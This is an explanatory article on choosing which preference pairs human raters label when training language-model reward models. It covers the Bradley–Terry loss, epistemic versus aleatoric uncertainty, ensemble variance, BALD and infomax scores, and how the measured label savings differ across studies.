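# Choosing which preference pairs people should label when training language-model reward models: selection scores and measured label savings

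## Preference pairs, reward models and what counts as a saved label

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, and then to imitate example answers that people have written. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Each comparison uses a preference pair, which is a prompt with two candidate responses, and a rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

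Labeling takes time and money, and a language model can generate many more pairs than people can label, so developers have to choose which pairs to send to raters. The simplest method is random selection, which draws pairs uniformly. The alternative is to use an acquisition function, which scores each unlabeled pair by how useful its label is likely to be, and have raters label the highest-scoring pairs first.

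Researchers disagree widely about how much it helps to choose which preference pairs people label. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found no benefit over random selection, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on one dataset and 68% fewer on another. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional procedure trained on 200,000. These studies used different baselines and produced their pairs in different ways, so comparing them requires first knowing what a label does in training.

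### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example of a preference pair. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. Some labeling interfaces also have raters score the strength of their preference, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually uses only which response they preferred.

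A reward model is a model trained on many such labels to give each response a numerical score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, because only the difference between scores matters, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

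Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For one pair, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the log-loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and the training procedure adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average of this quantity over all labeled pairs. Suppose the current scores gave the chosen response a 90% chance of winning. The loss is then about 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10%, where the rater has contradicted a confident prediction, it is 2.30. The size of the correction follows the same pattern, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference equals, in magnitude, one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. A label that confirms a 99% prediction changes almost nothing. Selection methods exist because of this unevenness, and their difficulty is that they must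 guess at the value of a label before anyone has supplied it.

Developers build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that outputs text with a small "head" that outputs one number, the response's score. If the head is linear and the rest of the network stays frozen, the score is a weighted sum of the features that the network computes for the response (4,096 features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Liu and colleagues show that fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

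The trained reward model stands in for the raters. Usually, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Some experiments instead use a simpler method called best-of-N, in which the language model generates N responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward-model score becomes the answer.

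Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on labeled pairs without a separate reward model. It minimizes the same log-loss, but replaces r(x, y) with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy.

### What the labels cost

Gleave and Irving illustrate the labor involved with 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each, which would take about 8,300 hours. That is slightly more than four years of work for one person at 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year. The number of comparisons is realistic, since an earlier project on summarizing Reddit posts and news articles needed nearly that many before its model's summaries beat human-written reference summaries.

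Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and larger programs cost millions. Rushing raters can also make their labels less reliable. In another early project, researchers collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but the resulting model copied the opening sentences of the article. They blamed time pressure on the raters, who had favored copied text because they could quickly tell it was accurate. A developer who needs fewer labels can have raters make each one more carefully.

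### The selection loop

Choosing which preference pairs to label is a case of active learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as choosing data points so that a learner reaches a desired level of performance with as few labels as possible. For preference pairs, the procedure runs in a loop.

1. **Candidates.** The developer assembles unlabeled pairs, either from an existing collection or by having language models write new responses.
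2. **Score.** The acquisition function gives each candidate a number, usually computed from the current reward model's predictions and some estimate of how far to trust them.
3. **Batch.** The highest-scoring pairs, up to a set number, go to the raters.
4. **Labels.** For each pair in the batch, a rater picks the better response. In many experiments a simulated rater, that is, another model, does this in place of a person.
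5. **Retraining.** The new labels join the old ones, the developer updates the reward model, and the loop returns to the first step.

Random selection skips the second step and fills the batch by lottery. In a clean experiment everything else stays the same.

Researchers choose pairs in batches because retraining a large reward model after every comparison is impractical. Updating after each label would be better, since one label can make a neighboring pair uninformative. Asghari and colleagues update after every 64 prompts, which is easy with a simulated rater that answers immediately. Human labels arrive more slowly. Under the typical vendor contract that Lambert describes, data arrives weekly over about six weeks, which allows perhaps half a dozen rounds. With batches that large, most scores are out of date by the time raters reach the pairs.

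Scoring pairs also takes computation, so researchers sometimes score only some of them. At each step, Gleave and Irving drew 16 pairs at random and labeled the best of those rather than ranking their whole collection, so even their selective methods chose from a random sample.

### Fixed pools, generated candidates and two kinds of random

The candidates in the first step come from one of two places, and the choice changes what an experiment can show.

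With a fixed pool, the pairs already exist. Gleave and Irving used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had labeled for the earlier summarization project. They hid the labels and let each method reveal 4,096 of them. Random selection here means drawing uniformly from the pool, and each draw determines the prompt and both responses. Melo and colleagues did the same, because a pool let them test against real human judgments without a simulator. However, no method can request a pair that isn't in the pool, and Gleave and Irving caution that their setup may understate what selection could do for this reason. Also, as the budget approaches the size of the pool, selective and random labeling converge on the same data, so any advantage disappears.

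When candidate responses are generated, the pairs do not exist until the loop runs. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) drew prompts at random, had a small Google model write 100 responses to each, and selected two. Each prompt therefore has 4,950 possible pairs, and the method controls only which pair is compared. These new responses had no human labels, so the researchers used a simulated rater, a reward model built on a much larger language model and fitted to human preference data. Their baseline, "passive exploration", labels two ordinary samples from the language model, which is equivalent to picking two of the 100 responses at random.

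The equivalence fails when the candidates come from many models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected one response per prompt from each of 30 models of very different sizes, and their random baseline draws a pair uniformly from those 30 responses. Such a pair will often contain one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, whereas two samples from a single model tend to be closer in quality. Oh and colleagues also draw uniformly from generated responses, but theirs come from the model being trained, so the candidates change as the model does. All three baselines select pairs at random, but they produce quite different training data.

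Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold label saving against offline RLHF, in which the starting model writes every response and training begins only after all the labels are in. Their method selects which pairs to label, but it also updates the language model continually as labels arrive, and some of the saving must come from those updates. They also tested a version that keeps the continual updates but picks the two responses to be labeled at random from sixteen. This version is closer to a random-selection baseline than offline RLHF is.

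### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

When a reward model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance, there are two very different explanations.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more labels can reduce it. Suppose a reward model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts has to compare two summaries of a newspaper article, one of which gets the main fact wrong. Nearly every rater would choose the accurate summary, but the model's predicted probability for that choice is near 50% because its training data contained nothing similar. Some labels on news summaries would move the prediction away from 50%.

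Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the raters' own disagreement or inconsistency, and it remains no matter how many pairs they label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response goes through the considerations in 356 words, while the other leaves the choice to personal preference in 53. Raters split over how much detail they wanted. Asking a hundred more people would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

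The distinction has an exact form, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, sets out. Let p be the probability that the first response wins according to one reward function, and consider all the reward functions that remain plausible given the labels so far. The variance of the next label then splits in two:

total variance = variance of p across reward functions + average of p(1 − p)

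The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If two equally plausible reward functions give p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 for the news summaries, the total is 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. If both give p = 0.5 for the necklace, the total is still 0.25, but none of it is epistemic. A single reward model would predict 50% in both cases, so an acquisition function that favors predictions near one half (uncertainty sampling) would score the two pairs equally, even though the news summaries are worth labeling and the necklace is a matter of taste.

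Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements they analyzed came from differences in taste or vague prompts, and fewer came from plain error. They also found that standard reward models give contested pairs score differences about as large as those they give pairs on which raters agree. A confident prediction is therefore poor evidence that people would agree, and estimates of aleatoric uncertainty based on the reward model's own output have the same weakness.

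### Label saving

Label saving is the fraction of labels that a method avoids in reaching the same performance as random selection or another named baseline. If the baseline needs N labels to reach some level and the method needs n, then

saving = 1 − n/N, and efficiency multiplier = N/n = 1 / (1 − saving)

The 33% saving that Melo and colleagues report therefore makes each label worth about 1.5 baseline labels, and their 68% saving makes it worth about 3.1. A 90% saving would make it worth 10. These multipliers rise steeply at high savings, where they can mislead. On a job of 100,000 labels, going from no saving to 33% saves 33,000 comparisons, while going from 68% to 90% saves another 22,000, although the multiplier more than triples.

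A saving also depends on the level of performance at which it is measured, so Dwaracherla and colleagues plot the labels needed at a series of levels. Asghari and colleagues expect their advantage to grow from tenfold to a thousandfold by the time their method has used a million labels, but they are extrapolating from their curves and have not run an experiment of that size. Studies may measure performance by how well the reward model predicts held-out human choices, or by how often the language model's answers beat those of a reference model, and a saving on one measure may not carry over to the other. The fraction also excludes the computation used to score candidates.

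Some experiments don't measure label savings in this sense. Oh and colleagues gave selective and random labeling the same budget and compared the resulting models. A tie is good evidence that selection did not help, but a difference could not be converted into a percentage of labels saved without knowing how quickly performance was still rising with more labels.

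## Ensemble variance and information gain as scores for a pair

To tell pairs like the news summaries and the necklace apart, an acquisition function needs predictions from several reward models that all fit the existing labels. Researchers usually get these from an ensemble, made up of either separate reward models or small output networks on one shared language model. Melo and colleagues use small networks of a few million parameters each on a frozen language model, because fine-tuning several copies of a model with billions of parameters would take too much compute.

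The members of an ensemble are trained on the same labels but start from different random parameters. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalize each member for moving away from its starting parameters. The members' predictions for a pair still converge when many labels are relevant to it. With few relevant labels, the predictions keep more of their initial differences, which the acquisition function uses as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

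### Three scores and four pairs

Suppose an ensemble has K members, and member i gives the first response a probability pᵢ of winning. Let p̄ be the average of these predictions. The scores also need a measure of how unpredictable a two-way choice is, which is its entropy:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. The three scores are then

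uncertainty sampling = −|p̄ − ½|

ensemble variance = (1/K) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

BALD = h(p̄) − (1/K) Σ h(pᵢ)

Uncertainty sampling also works without an ensemble, using a single model's prediction in place of p̄. Scoring pairs by h(p̄) would rank them in the same order as uncertainty sampling. Ensemble variance is the epistemic term of the earlier variance formula, with the K members representing all the reward functions that remain plausible. BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is high when the average prediction is close to 1/2 but each member's prediction is close to 0 or 1.

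Four pairs and an ensemble of four members show how the scores differ.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Mean | Distance of mean from ½ | Variance | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.35, 0.35, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.0144 | 0.11 |

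Pair A is like the necklace and pair B like the news summaries. Uncertainty sampling gives A, B and C the same score, so it could use all the labels on pairs like A, where every ensemble member already predicts a toss-up. Variance and BALD both give A a score of zero and rank B first, but variance ranks C above D and BALD does the reverse.

### Why variance and BALD disagree

BALD measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which members are right. For pair D, if all four members are equally likely to be correct, the two confident members (99%) start with half the weight and the two cautious ones (75%) with the other half. The members' average probability that the rater picks the second response is 13%. That choice is 25 times as probable under the cautious members as under the confident ones, so it would raise the cautious members' share of the weight to 96% and remove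 0.76 bits of uncertainty. If the rater picks the first response, which has a probability of 87%, the confident members' share rises only to 57% and the label removes about 0.01 bits. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.11 bits, as in the table. For pair C, either choice shifts the weight to 65% against 35%, which removes 0.07 bits.

Almost all of D's value therefore comes from an unlikely result. Variance doesn't reflect this because it measures gaps between probabilities, and near 0 and 1 even large differences in reward-model scores produce small gaps. In those scores, the confident and cautious members disagree about the first response's lead by 3.5 points in pair D, while the two groups in pair C disagree by only 1.2.

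A short derivation connects the two scores. BALD equals the average, over members, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the member's prediction and p̄. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and for two nearby predictions it is approximately (pᵢ − p̄)² / (2p̄(1 − p̄)). Averaging over the members gives

BALD ≈ variance / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, uses the same two steps in a proof about how much raters' labels reveal.

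The p̄(1 − p̄) in the denominator is the total variance of a label, so BALD is roughly half the share of that variance that is epistemic, whereas ensemble variance is the epistemic amount itself. That share is 64% for B, 9% for C and 13% for D, which explains the reversal. The approximation gives 0.46 bits for B, 0.06 for C and 0.09 for D. These values are too low for B and D, where the ensemble members' predictions are far apart, but they rank the three pairs correctly.

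Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, had already derived variance as the leading term of the same information measure, to explain why variance worked well for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Their expansion multiplies the variance by a constant. Their estimate agrees with the formula above when p̄ is one half, but it is too small for lopsided pairs and would still score D below C.

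The choice between variance and BALD matters only for pairs whose mean prediction p̄ is far from 0.5. When p̄ is between 0.3 and 0.7, the denominator is between 0.42 and 0.5, so the two scores produce nearly the same ranking. At p̄ = 0.9 the denominator is 0.18, so the same variance yields a BALD score 2.8 times as high as at p̄ = 0.5.

Pair D's advantage over pair C under BALD depends on taking extreme predictions literally. If raters accidentally reversed one label in ten and the ensemble members' predictions were adjusted for these errors, the predictions for pair D would change from 99% and 75% to about 89% and 70%. Its BALD score would fall from 0.11 to 0.04 bits. Pair C's score would also fall to 0.04 bits, so D's advantage would disappear. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labelers at 60% to 75%, which suggests that predictions of 99% should be uncommon in a well-calibrated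 reward model. Where they are common, overconfidence probably explains some of BALD's preference for lopsided pairs.

### Where the scores came from

People scored observations by the information they should provide long before language models existed. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, developed for communication, to the design of experiments. A scientist describes current knowledge as a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and picks the experiment expected to narrow it most. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, applied this approach to choosing training data and derived three criteria, each measuring information about a different quantity.

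Calculating information gain directly takes a great deal of computation. For every candidate pair, the learner has to refit its model once for each possible label and measure the remaining uncertainty. With a pool the size of Gleave and Irving's, choosing one pair takes 185,716 refits.

A committee of models can approximate information gain with less computation. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training an even number of models on the same examples and asking for a label wherever half the models predict one answer and half the other. The paper illustrates the method with the game of high-low, in which a learner guesses a teacher's secret number between 0 and 1 and is told whether each guess is too high or too low. Guessing the midpoint of the remaining interval always gains exactly one bit of information. Random guesses increasingly land outside the interval,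 where the answer is already known, so their expected gain shrinks in proportion to the interval's length. A large committee whose members are spread evenly over the interval will split in half near the midpoint, so its queries gain close to one bit each.

In this setting, the learner's error falls exponentially with the number of queries chosen by the committee, but only as an inverse power of the number chosen at random. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that even a two-member committee gives the exponential rate, as long as the information gained per query stays above some positive minimum.

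These results assume noise-free answers, but raters' preferences are noisy. An evenly split committee gains one bit from a noise-free answer but only 0.07 bits from a label for pair C, so it would take at least fifteen such labels to supply one bit. Counting votes also ignores how confident the members are. Pairs B and C both split the committee two against two, although B's label gives eight times as much information. Vote counting would never select pair D, because all four members vote for the first response.

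Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered the committee's assumptions problematic for real tasks and used a single classifier instead. Their method, which they named uncertainty sampling, picked the news headlines whose predicted probability of belonging to a category was closest to 0.5. It reduced the labels needed by up to 500-fold compared with random selection, far more than any saving reported for preference pairs. But the categories were rare, covering 0.07% to 0.5% of the headlines each, so a random sample of several hundred might contain no positive example. Preference pairs have no rare class, because swapping the order of the two responses turns one label into the other. The 500-fold figure is therefore not a realistic guide to the savings possible for reward models.

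Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues introduced BALD in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). They rewrote Lindley's criterion, the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters, as the difference between two entropies of the label. The two expressions are equal, which is why reweighting the members for pair D gave the same 0.11 bits as the formula. The rewritten version needs only the current model's predictions, with no refitting, so scoring even a large pool is practical.

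Houlsby and colleagues also showed why the second entropy matters. One of their artificial datasets had a block of randomly labeled points on the boundary between two classes. Choosing points by the entropy of the average prediction alone did badly there, as did counting committee votes, because both methods kept selecting those points. When the labels had no noise, entropy alone did as well as BALD. The researchers extended BALD to preferences by treating each comparison as a classification of the difference between two scores, and it beat random selection on three small preference datasets. These experiments used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty is much easier to calculate than a neural network's. Even so, BALD sometimes did poorly on the first few points, before there was enough data to estimate the model's uncertainty well, so the researchers suggested choosing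 those points at random.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced ensemble variance to modern preference learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They used comparisons between short clips of behavior to train software agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Each reward model in an ensemble predicted the winners of many candidate pairs, and raters compared the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance across the ensemble. Christiano and colleagues called this method "a crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse in some tasks.

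### Two methods called infomax

Two studies use the name "infomax" for different scores. Dwaracherla and colleagues use it for ensemble variance. For each prompt, they select the two responses whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble.

Melikidze and colleagues define infomax as the width of a confidence interval for the preference probability, a method they credit to a 2021 paper on bandit problems. They first calculate each response's average reward r and standard deviation s across the ensemble, then set bounds at r + βs and r − βs, where β controls how cautious the bounds are. The highest plausible preference probability for a pair uses the first response's upper bound and the second's lower bound, and the lowest uses the reverse. The score is the difference between those two probabilities.

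The variance and the interval width can lead to opposite choices about whether to label a pair. Suppose one ensemble member scores a pair of responses 3 and 1, and another scores them −1 and −3. Both members give the first response a two-point lead and an 88% chance of winning, so the variance is zero and a label could not show which member is right. But each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2 across the members, so with β = 1 the plausible lead runs from −2 to 6 points. The probability of winning then runs from 12% to 99.8%, an interval 0.88 wide, which is close to the maximum of 1.

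This could happen in practice because the log-loss depends only on score differences, so it does not keep two members at the same overall level, although a penalty on the parameters may hold them close. An interval built from separate bounds on each response can therefore include harmless differences in level as uncertainty about the preference. A good or bad result for infomax in one of these studies is weak evidence about the method in the other.

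### What the scores assume

Ensemble variance, BALD and both versions of infomax assume that disagreement between ensemble members is a sign of error. But the members share their training labels and often the same underlying language model, so they can also share mistakes. If the labels so far have mostly favored longer responses, all four members might give a long, wrong answer a 95% chance of beating a short, correct one. Variance and BALD would be zero, so the pair would stay unlabeled even though its label would be very useful. Members can also disagree only because of their random starting points, when their average is already correct. Experiments on human labels can test whether disagreement tracks error.

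BALD also assumes that raters choose as the reward model describes. MacKay warned that all three of his information criteria depended on having the right set of hypotheses, and thought this might be their main weakness. The assumption may fail for preference labels because, as Xing notes, raters have limited attention. A pair can split them evenly either because the responses are about equally good or because the difference is hard to notice, as with a fluent answer that contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, halving attention when it is already low cuts the information in each label to about a quarter, and with no attention the label is random and contains no information about quality.

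Ensemble members could disagree sharply about such an answer, as in pair B, and BALD would estimate that the label provides 0.53 bits of information. If the raters miss the error, the label will provide much less than that and may push the reward model toward the members that are wrong. Giving raters more time or better tools might solve this problem, but choosing pairs more cleverly does not.

Real votes show some evidence of misfit, though it is small. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and found more circular patterns (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce. Giving each model a single score cannot represent such patterns. After adjusting for sampling noise, using single scores lost about 0.0013 bits per vote, far less than the BALD scores of pairs B, C and D. However, the votes were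 pooled over many prompts and users, which can itself create circular patterns and can also hide larger misfits on individual pairs.

Finally, these scores treat all uncertainty as worth removing. That suited Lindley, who was explicitly concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. But a developer training a chatbot has to decide which response the model should give, and Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can use labels on responses already known to be poor. Christiano and colleagues thought the ideal score would be the expected value of the information, which credits a label only for the improvement it brings, but left that to future work. Variance and BALD also score each pair on its own, so a batch of high-scoring pairs can contain many that would teach the reward model the same thing.

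## Ensemble disagreement tested on human labels

Researchers hoped ensemble variance would help because of the experiments with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models from scratch. When they needed labels, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they could send out for labeling and kept the 10% with the highest variance. They then repeated the training with pairs chosen at random. By Gleave and Irving's count, selecting pairs by variance improved learning in about three quarters of the tasks.

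A program, rather than people, supplied the labels for that comparison, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. It always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so apart from ties the labels had no aleatoric uncertainty. This is the easy case for any method that looks for uncertain pairs. Each result was an average of only five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated the mixed results and found that whether selection beats random choice depends strongly on the environment and the task.

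Saving labels also mattered less in that setting. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation in a training run. Christiano and colleagues concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Gleave and Irving assume that each comparison of summaries takes five minutes. At that rate, 5,000 labels would take 417 hours and cost about $3,000 at the same wage.

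### The first test on language models

Gleave and Irving built their ensemble from a 417-million-parameter language model in DeepMind's Gopher family. For each member, they copied the whole model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned every parameter. They also used bagging, which gives each member a different sample of the labels. In their version, each member either counted each label twice or ignored it, with equal probability.

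Each run chose 4,096 pairs of Reddit summaries, each the highest-scoring of 16 random candidates. The highest of 16 scores falls on average at the 94th percentile of the pool. Christiano and colleagues kept the top tenth, which averages the 95th percentile, so the two studies were about equally selective.

Gleave and Irving tried uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a single-draw form of Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and labels the candidate for which that member predicts the highest reward. They ran each method with five random seeds. None produced significantly more accurate reward models than random selection at 1,024 or 4,096 labels. The same was true on summaries of news articles, a type of text absent from the training labels.

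Thompson sampling was at a disadvantage in this test because it is designed to find good responses, while test accuracy counts good and bad ones equally. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling was hurt by aleatoric uncertainty, which was often large and varied widely between pairs. The model's predictions were reasonably well calibrated: when it gave a response a 70% chance of being chosen, raters chose it about 70% of the time. But this calibration concerns total uncertainty and does not separate out the epistemic part.

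Ensemble variance was supposed to solve that problem, so its failure was surprising, but the experiment is weak evidence against modest label savings. Even with all 92,858 training labels, a reward model of this size agreed with raters on only 61.8% of test pairs, with a 95% confidence interval across five seeds of plus or minus three points. Since guessing gives 50%, the 4.5 doublings from 4,096 labels to the full pool can have added at most 2.6 points each on average. A method that halved the labels needed would gain about as much as one doubling, which is easy to miss if results at 4,096 labels also varied by three points.

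### Separating bad estimates from a bad score

Gleave and Irving saw several possible reasons for the result. Disagreement between ensemble members might be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate might be good, but variance might be a poor way to turn it into a score. Or the pairs might all be about equally informative, in which case no method could do much better than random selection.

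Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's errors are larger on pairs where its members disagree more. A single human label can't show whether a predicted preference probability of 60% was correct, so they trained a reward model on the full set of human labels and treated it as an oracle labeler. They drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, which meant they knew the true probability behind every label, and trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs. For each pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

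The Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members. This correlation is 1 if ranking the pairs by disagreement puts them in the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. It rose with the size of the ensemble, reaching 0.36 with 42 members, and rose modestly with the size of the language model. Bagging seemed to help slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error.

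A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in how the errors rank. Gleave and Irving concluded that the failure was largely due to poor uncertainty estimates. They doubted that the choice of score alone explained it, since variance had worked for Christiano and colleagues.

Even perfect estimates would not produce a correlation of 1, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Suppose the ensemble's variance were exactly right for every pair, the errors were normally distributed, and about two-thirds of the variances lay within a factor of 2.7 of the median. The correlation would then be only about 0.4. A value of 0.36 could therefore mean that the estimates were bad, or that uncertainty did not differ much between pairs. In the second case, any selection method would have little to exploit.

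Gleave and Irving acknowledged that the dataset could affect both the quality of the estimates and how well random selection performs. They suggested finding the upper limit directly, by repeatedly adding whichever pair most improved accuracy on held-out data, but left that experiment to others.

### Ensemble members that are too alike

Gleave and Irving's favored explanation was that their ensemble members were too similar. All of them started as copies of one pretrained model and differed at first only in the last layer. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps the members similar. If this explanation is right, the usual practice of starting from a single large pretrained model makes uncertainty harder to estimate. They proposed pretraining several smaller models instead, or building uncertainty into pretraining. They did not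 test the explanation by comparing ensembles with different amounts of shared pretraining.

Extrapolating from their curve, they also thought ensembles of thousands might be good enough, but there is reason to doubt this. A variance computed from three predictions is typically off by about its own size, while one computed from 42 is off by about a fifth. Much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may reflect this gain in precision, and ensembles larger than 42 can gain little more. Adding more copies of the same pretrained model would make the estimate of their disagreement more precise, but wouldn't make the disagreement itself more useful.

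The experiments covered only summary judging, a narrow task compared with open-ended conversation. Because the pool of pairs was fixed, they also couldn't include pairs designed to be informative. Melo and colleagues later did beat random selection on human labels, using a version of BALD that also favors varied prompts.

### Small networks with a random component

Most later studies shared even more between ensemble members, putting small output networks on top of a single language model rather than pretraining several. Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. Asghari and colleagues used 100 larger networks, which together added less than 5% to a model of nine billion parameters.

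If ensemble members disagree too little because they are similar, members that share nearly everything should disagree even less. The remedy is to add a source of disagreement that training removes only where there are labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their penalty for moving away from the starting parameters to do this. They weakened the penalty as labels accumulated, so that the data gradually had more influence, and tuned a scale factor that sets how widely the members disagree.

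Asghari and colleagues built the disagreement into the architecture. The reward from member i is a sum of two networks' outputs:

rᵢ(x, y) = fᵢ(x, y) + gᵢ(x, y)

Training adjusts fᵢ but never changes gᵢ, a prior network with random parameters. Suppose the first member's prior network puts a response two points ahead, the second's puts it two points behind, and both trainable networks start near zero. If many labels on similar pairs show the response winning 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead, f₁ learns to subtract one point and f₂ to add three, so both members predict 73%. For a pair unlike any in the labels, the labels don't train f₁ or f₂ to make these corrections, so the members still predict 88% and 12%.

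Before any labels arrive, this kind of disagreement mostly reflects how differently the language model represents the two responses. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. Among sixteen responses, scored with the ensemble's initial parameters, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random networks tend to give similar scores to inputs with similar features, which is enough to avoid wasting a label on two versions of the same answer.

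The shared features also limit what ensemble disagreement can detect. If the language model represents a correct answer and a subtly wrong one almost identically, all 100 members will score them almost identically, and the variance will be close to zero.

These ensembles belong to a broader class called epistemic neural networks, which take an extra input, the epistemic index. Each value of the index produces a different reward function, and in an ensemble the index is the member's number. Another design, the epinet, is a small added network that takes the features and a random index, so it can produce any number of reward functions without storing a separate network for each. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2023) found that an epinet matched large ensembles on small artificial problems with orders of magnitude less computation.

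### Testing several predictions at once

Checking predictions one label at a time cannot show whether an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The ensemble's average prediction is 50% for both the news summaries and the necklace, and a single reward model that outputs 50% does just as well on any one label.

The difference appears with two labels. For the necklace, every member predicts 50%, so the chance that two raters both choose the first response is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For the news summaries, half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%, so the chance is (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 41%. If both raters choose the first summary, the log-loss for the two labels together is 0.89 under the ensemble and 1.39 under a single model that always predicts 50%. If the raters split, the ensemble's loss is 2.41 and the single model's is still 1.39. Disagreement between members therefore improves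 this joint log-loss only where more labels would settle which response raters prefer.

Osband and colleagues compared several kinds of network on classification problems generated by small random networks. After tuning, most methods predicted single labels about as well as one ordinary network. They differed clearly when predicting ten labels together, and the methods with better joint predictions also tended to make better decisions in separate tests. The researchers explain why with an example in which all but one of the actions are known to give a reward at random half the time. The remaining action either always gives a reward or never does, with equal probability. Every action has a 50% chance of giving a reward on the next try, so only a joint prediction over several tries shows which one is worth trying.

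Dwaracherla and colleagues ran this kind of test on reward models for language, each trained on 40,000 simulated labels. Their ensemble and a single reward model had similar loss on individual labels, but the ensemble's joint loss was much lower. The labels were noisy. Two draws for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, as they would if raters split 75% to 25%. So the ensemble could detect epistemic uncertainty despite considerable aleatoric uncertainty, at least when the simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

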